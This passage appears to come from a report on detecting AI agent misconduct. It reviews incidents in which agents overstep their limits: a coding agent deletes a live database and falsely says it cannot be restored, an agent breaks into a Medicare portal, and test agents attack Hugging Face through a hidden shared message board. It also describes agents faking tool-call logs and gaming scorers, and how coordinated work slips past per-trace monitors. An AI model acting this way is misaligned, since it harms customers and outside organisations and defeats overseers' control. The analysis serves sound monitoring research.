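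| Arrangement | Who could investigate a suspicious run | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider stores traffic for 30 days | Provider and deployer | Violations of rules the provider doesn't know, and slow campaigns whose early data is gone |
| Stored data stays in the customer's cloud | Customer, and the provider if it has access | Attacks by the customer, if it can delete the data |
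| Provider receives only a safety signal | Deployer | Misuse that the signal wasn't designed to detect |
| Cloud company stores the data | Cloud company and deployer | Campaigns spread over several clouds |
| Deployer monitors alone | Deployer | Patterns across customers, and deployers who are attackers |
| Outside researchers study grouped results | Provider | Rare events and, so far, business customers |

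For the refund agent, the shop should probably check its own rules and payments, while the provider looks for attacks that affect several customers. An auditor could test random runs from the shop's records. The contract should state who receives the provider's alarms, how quickly, and which parts of a trace each side may show the other. Without these terms, the provider might pause a run at night and email an address that nobody reads, and the shop may learn about the attack from its customers.

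These arrangements work only if someone has agreed to do the monitoring. They don't cover an employee who uses a chatbot on a personal phone, or a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines and keeps no logs.

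## What recent incidents show about detection

Published accounts of a handful of incidents since July 2025 give enough dates to show who noticed an agent's misconduct, how late, and from what evidence. One happened to a customer of an AI coding service. The others involved models at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in testing or training and often without the safeguards that customers' versions have. They are poor evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave, but more useful as tests of detection, because a developer can read its own agents' full reasoning.

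| Case | Began | First noticed | By whom, and from what | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit's agent deletes a customer's database | By July 18, 2025 | By July 18, 2025 | The customer, while using the agent | July 18, 2025 |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | April 2026 | By July 30 | Anthropic disclosed it | July 30 |
| OpenAI's agents leave notes for one another | May 12 | About May 26 | An OpenAI team that observed one agent | August 5 |
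| An OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | September 24 |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | Hugging Face, which shut them out; OpenAI made the link on July 20 | July 16 |
| An OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | September 20 | By September 25 | OpenAI reported it | By September 25 |

### A deleted database

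Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) says he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system, according to Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025).

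Lemkin noticed the loss himself and posted about it on July 18. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began his public reply with "We saw Jason's post", so the company's leaders may have learned of the loss from that post.

The agent also gave a false account of the damage. It told Lemkin that nothing could restore the database because it had destroyed every version. His posts in LatestLY show that he later found a rollback (a return to an earlier saved copy) worked. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

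Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a language model will produce a plausible reason for almost any action when asked. The chat Lemkin kept shows what he told the agent and what it answered, but an investigator would need the trace from before the deletion to find out why the agent ran the command.

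A gate that refused every command to delete live data during the freeze would almost certainly have prevented the loss. The rule is short, requires no judgement about what Lemkin wanted, and covers an action that had to pass through the database. Masad's fixes included separating development databases from live ones (SFist, 2025), which has much the same effect. A learned baseline would probably have done worse, because coding agents delete and rebuild test databases all the time. Catching the false claim about recovery would have required checking it against the backup system's own records, just as the shop checks a refund message against the payment company's list.

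### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

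Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security staff had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of old evaluation and training runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI had sent it 84 days after the portal was accessed, taking up to 55 days to notice the incident and at least 29 more to tell the agency.

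The agency's own monitoring didn't raise the alarm either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why.

OpenAI was able to reconstruct the run from the records two months later, so the evidence for an earlier alarm existed in June. A second model reading the trace live could have detected a refusal followed by unauthorised actions. It is less clear whether that model would have raised a usable alarm, because OpenAI reconstructed the run in August, when it already knew from the Hugging Face attack what kind of behaviour to look for. A live monitor would also need a very low false positive rate, since even 0.01% would produce 100,000 false alarms per billion runs.

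A written rule against creating files on other people's computers might also have helped. The agent created a small test file on the government's server, which a research agent has no reason to do. But a gate can't easily enforce such a rule, because an ordinary search form also sends data to a server. The portal's operator was in a better position to detect the intrusion, because a routine check for unexpected new files could have revealed it within a day or so, if the file was still there when the check ran.

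The case also shows that a website's operator may see a refused request as routine, whereas the agent's trace can show what the agent was trying to do. In September, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported the deputy prime minister's view that the agent's visits to three other Australian sites were "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the health agency that owned one of those sites.

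### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. From July 11 to 13, hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for something that would help them cheat on the test.

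Most belonged to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that in preliminary tests, the model's tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with a commercial product's instructions and software.

OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to be isolated left notes for one another. The team also saw instances of forbidden internet access.
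- On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared system, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the system and reported the flaw to its maker. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were online again the next day.

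These alarms were all real. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and didn't act on others. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant at the time. The responders fixed a software flaw, but the agents still tended to look for another.

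OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and announced a security incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the attack on Hugging Face came on July 19 and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls his favourite detail. Hugging Face had evidence of an intruder and OpenAI had the agents' traces, but the companies had to compare their evidence to establish that it came from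 the same incident.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents' reasoning was very open, and because it's hard to miss every member of a large group. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each of 50 agents on the board, and its misses were independent, it would catch at least one 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The real figure would be lower because one monitor's misses on near-identical agents wouldn't be independent.

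The claim still deserves caution because OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight and gives no false alarm rate. A day is also much less time than the company already had, since the May observation came more than six weeks before the attack and the June alarm came two weeks before. Stopping the tests in June and treating the message board as a serious violation would probably have prevented the attack, though the behaviour might have reappeared in another test.

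Output scoring would not have helped. An agent proves that it has broken into an ExploitGym target by submitting a secret string. The scorer checked the string but not how the agent had obtained it, so an agent that cheated could have earned a perfect score. OpenAI found the same weakness in training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it gained access to the original and copied it exactly. The training process scored the result without detecting the violation, so it rewarded the copy and made similar behaviour more likely.

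### Behaviour spread across many agents

Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

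A monitor that reads one trace at a time could have discovered that the board existed, because agents often remarked on it when they found it. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. But it would have struggled with much of what the agents did together:

- **Divided work.** One agent found working login details for Hugging Face, and another agent used a method that the first had discovered. Later agents specialised in different parts of the attack. Each trace contained a fragment.
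- **Delegation.** One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and those who received them often passed parts on. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen traces, the agent had at some point received work that started with this coordinator.
- **Deliberate sacrifice.** Some agents risked failing their own tasks to give the others information. A few crashed their own runs. Read alone, such a trace could look like an ordinary technical failure.
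- **Files in pieces.** Agents shared about 6,000 files by splitting them into more than a million entries, most of them meaningless separately.
- **Succession.** The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget, so the work continued beyond a single run.

Sacrifice is particularly hard for a baseline monitor to recognise. If one run sacrificed itself to help hundreds of others, the monitor would record only a short run that ended badly. Anthropic's GTG-1002 case presents the opposite problem, because each small job looked legitimate and only the combined traffic looked strange. A monitor needs to link runs to detect either case.

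The simplest link between runs is shared storage. If runs are supposed to be isolated, one run should never read a message that another wrote, and software can check this without interpreting the message. In this case, the agents wrote to a system that they legitimately used to install software. Normal use also created entries there, so a ban on all new entries would have stopped ordinary work. Counting new entries would have been easier. In the first three hours after the main board appeared, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, more than six a minute. Monitoring the system's traffic would probably have flagged the surge, especially as earlier activity had been heavy enough to crash the system.

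The refund shop's agents also share storage, since they write notes on orders that later runs can read. If one run writes "manager approved, skip the check" and a later run skips it, each trace contains only part of the violation. The shop would need to record which run wrote each note and which runs read it.

Some tasks also deserved closer monitoring than others. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Participation rose when agents could reason for longer. A company with limited staff time could start by monitoring long runs on tasks that agents never complete. This pattern comes from one test and one family of incidents, so it may not apply to customer service.

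### How far the logs can be trusted

In about 7% of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found tool calls that an agent had faked, so that the transcript showed one command when a different one had run. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests. They couldn't rule out having missed others, since a more skilful fake would be harder to find.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record.

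Despite this, the agents apparently didn't try to disguise their reasoning, which described the tampering openly. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and many seemed to assume that it wouldn't read their reasoning. A monitor that checked only tool calls could have accepted a fake, but one that also read the reasoning would often have found the plan behind it. An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might behave differently.

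Other gaps had ordinary causes. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct those times, and could test their method against exact times for only 20 tool calls. Resets of the agents' computing environments had also erased parts of many transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to related systems, so anyone using the copy has to trust, in part, that no agent had edited the board.

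The amount of material was another obstacle. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained millions of tokens, and the analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and it often accepted the attackers' descriptions of their own conduct. The investigators saw no sign that the model had deliberately deceived them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

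Even with this much evidence, the dates and sequence of the agents' actions are much better established than their motives, on which accounts differ. OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked, since many already believed that their tasks were impossible. Fortune (2026) quotes an employee who helped write Hugging Face's report as saying that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things".

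OpenAI also limited the outside investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and excluded the training that produced the behaviour, the later compromise of its own systems, and its response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether the planned fixes address the causes, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Outsiders still depend almost entirely on OpenAI's account of the missed alarms in May and June.

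### Two cases with fewer details

Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured cybersecurity tests. The first breach happened in April, so the disclosure came three to four months later, though Anthropic may have noticed some of the activity before disclosing it.

The most likely early warning would have come from a rule outside the model that allowed connections only to the machines set up for the test. A gate could have blocked any other connection, and a log would have recorded the attempt. Confidence in this is only moderate because the test was set up incorrectly, and whoever configured it might have made the same mistake in the list of allowed machines. A separate team would need to write or check the list.

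On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by September 25 it had said that it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. It therefore noticed the incident within five days at most, whereas 55 days may have passed before anyone noticed the Medicare incident.

That could mean OpenAI's monitoring had improved. In August the company had described an expanded system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. But two incidents can't establish a trend, and they weren't equally difficult to find. An unexpected connection to a known chatbot is easier to recognise than one unusual request among billions of visits to public websites. A record of all outgoing connections, kept outside the training environment, would very probably reveal a repeat.

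### Incidents that nobody found

The table includes only cases that somebody noticed and disclosed. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack, and without that attack, the run might have stayed unread. Earlier cases may also have gone unnoticed at companies that keep no traces to review.

This also makes detection delays look shorter than they are. Suppose ten similar incidents happen in June. Five are discovered within a week, and the other five after a year. A list drawn up in December would show an average delay of less than a week, because it would leave out the five incidents that were still undiscovered.

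The disclosed cases are also unusual in ways that made disclosure more likely. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident private once it found the link. Lemkin had an audience for his posts, while a small business that lost its customer list might only have written to Replit's support staff. Dramatic failures also attract reporters, unlike small, repeated ones such as a refund agent skipping an identity check twice a day for a year.

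A company that discloses more incidents may be looking harder for them. OpenAI's agents account for four of the six cases in the table, but two of those, the notes in May and the Medicare portal in June, became public only after the company examined its old records in detail. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report would therefore discourage them from searching.

Judgements about which monitor would have worked have a related weakness, because it's easy to design a rule for an accident that has already happened. None of the cases above shows how often the same rule would also have interrupted acceptable work. The judgement is most reliable for Replit, where one narrow ban covers the whole violation, and least reliable for Medicare, where a live monitor would have had to pick out one run among billions before anyone knew what to look for.

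Initial reports of an incident can also change. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later added that its agents had used four accounts on outside services, and argues that dated corrections like this are a strength because they let readers see what a company knew and when. Some details, such as the May message board, came out only in August. Anyone who read only the July announcement would have concluded that the first warning came on July 19, but an OpenAI team had watched an agent use the board almost eight weeks earlier.
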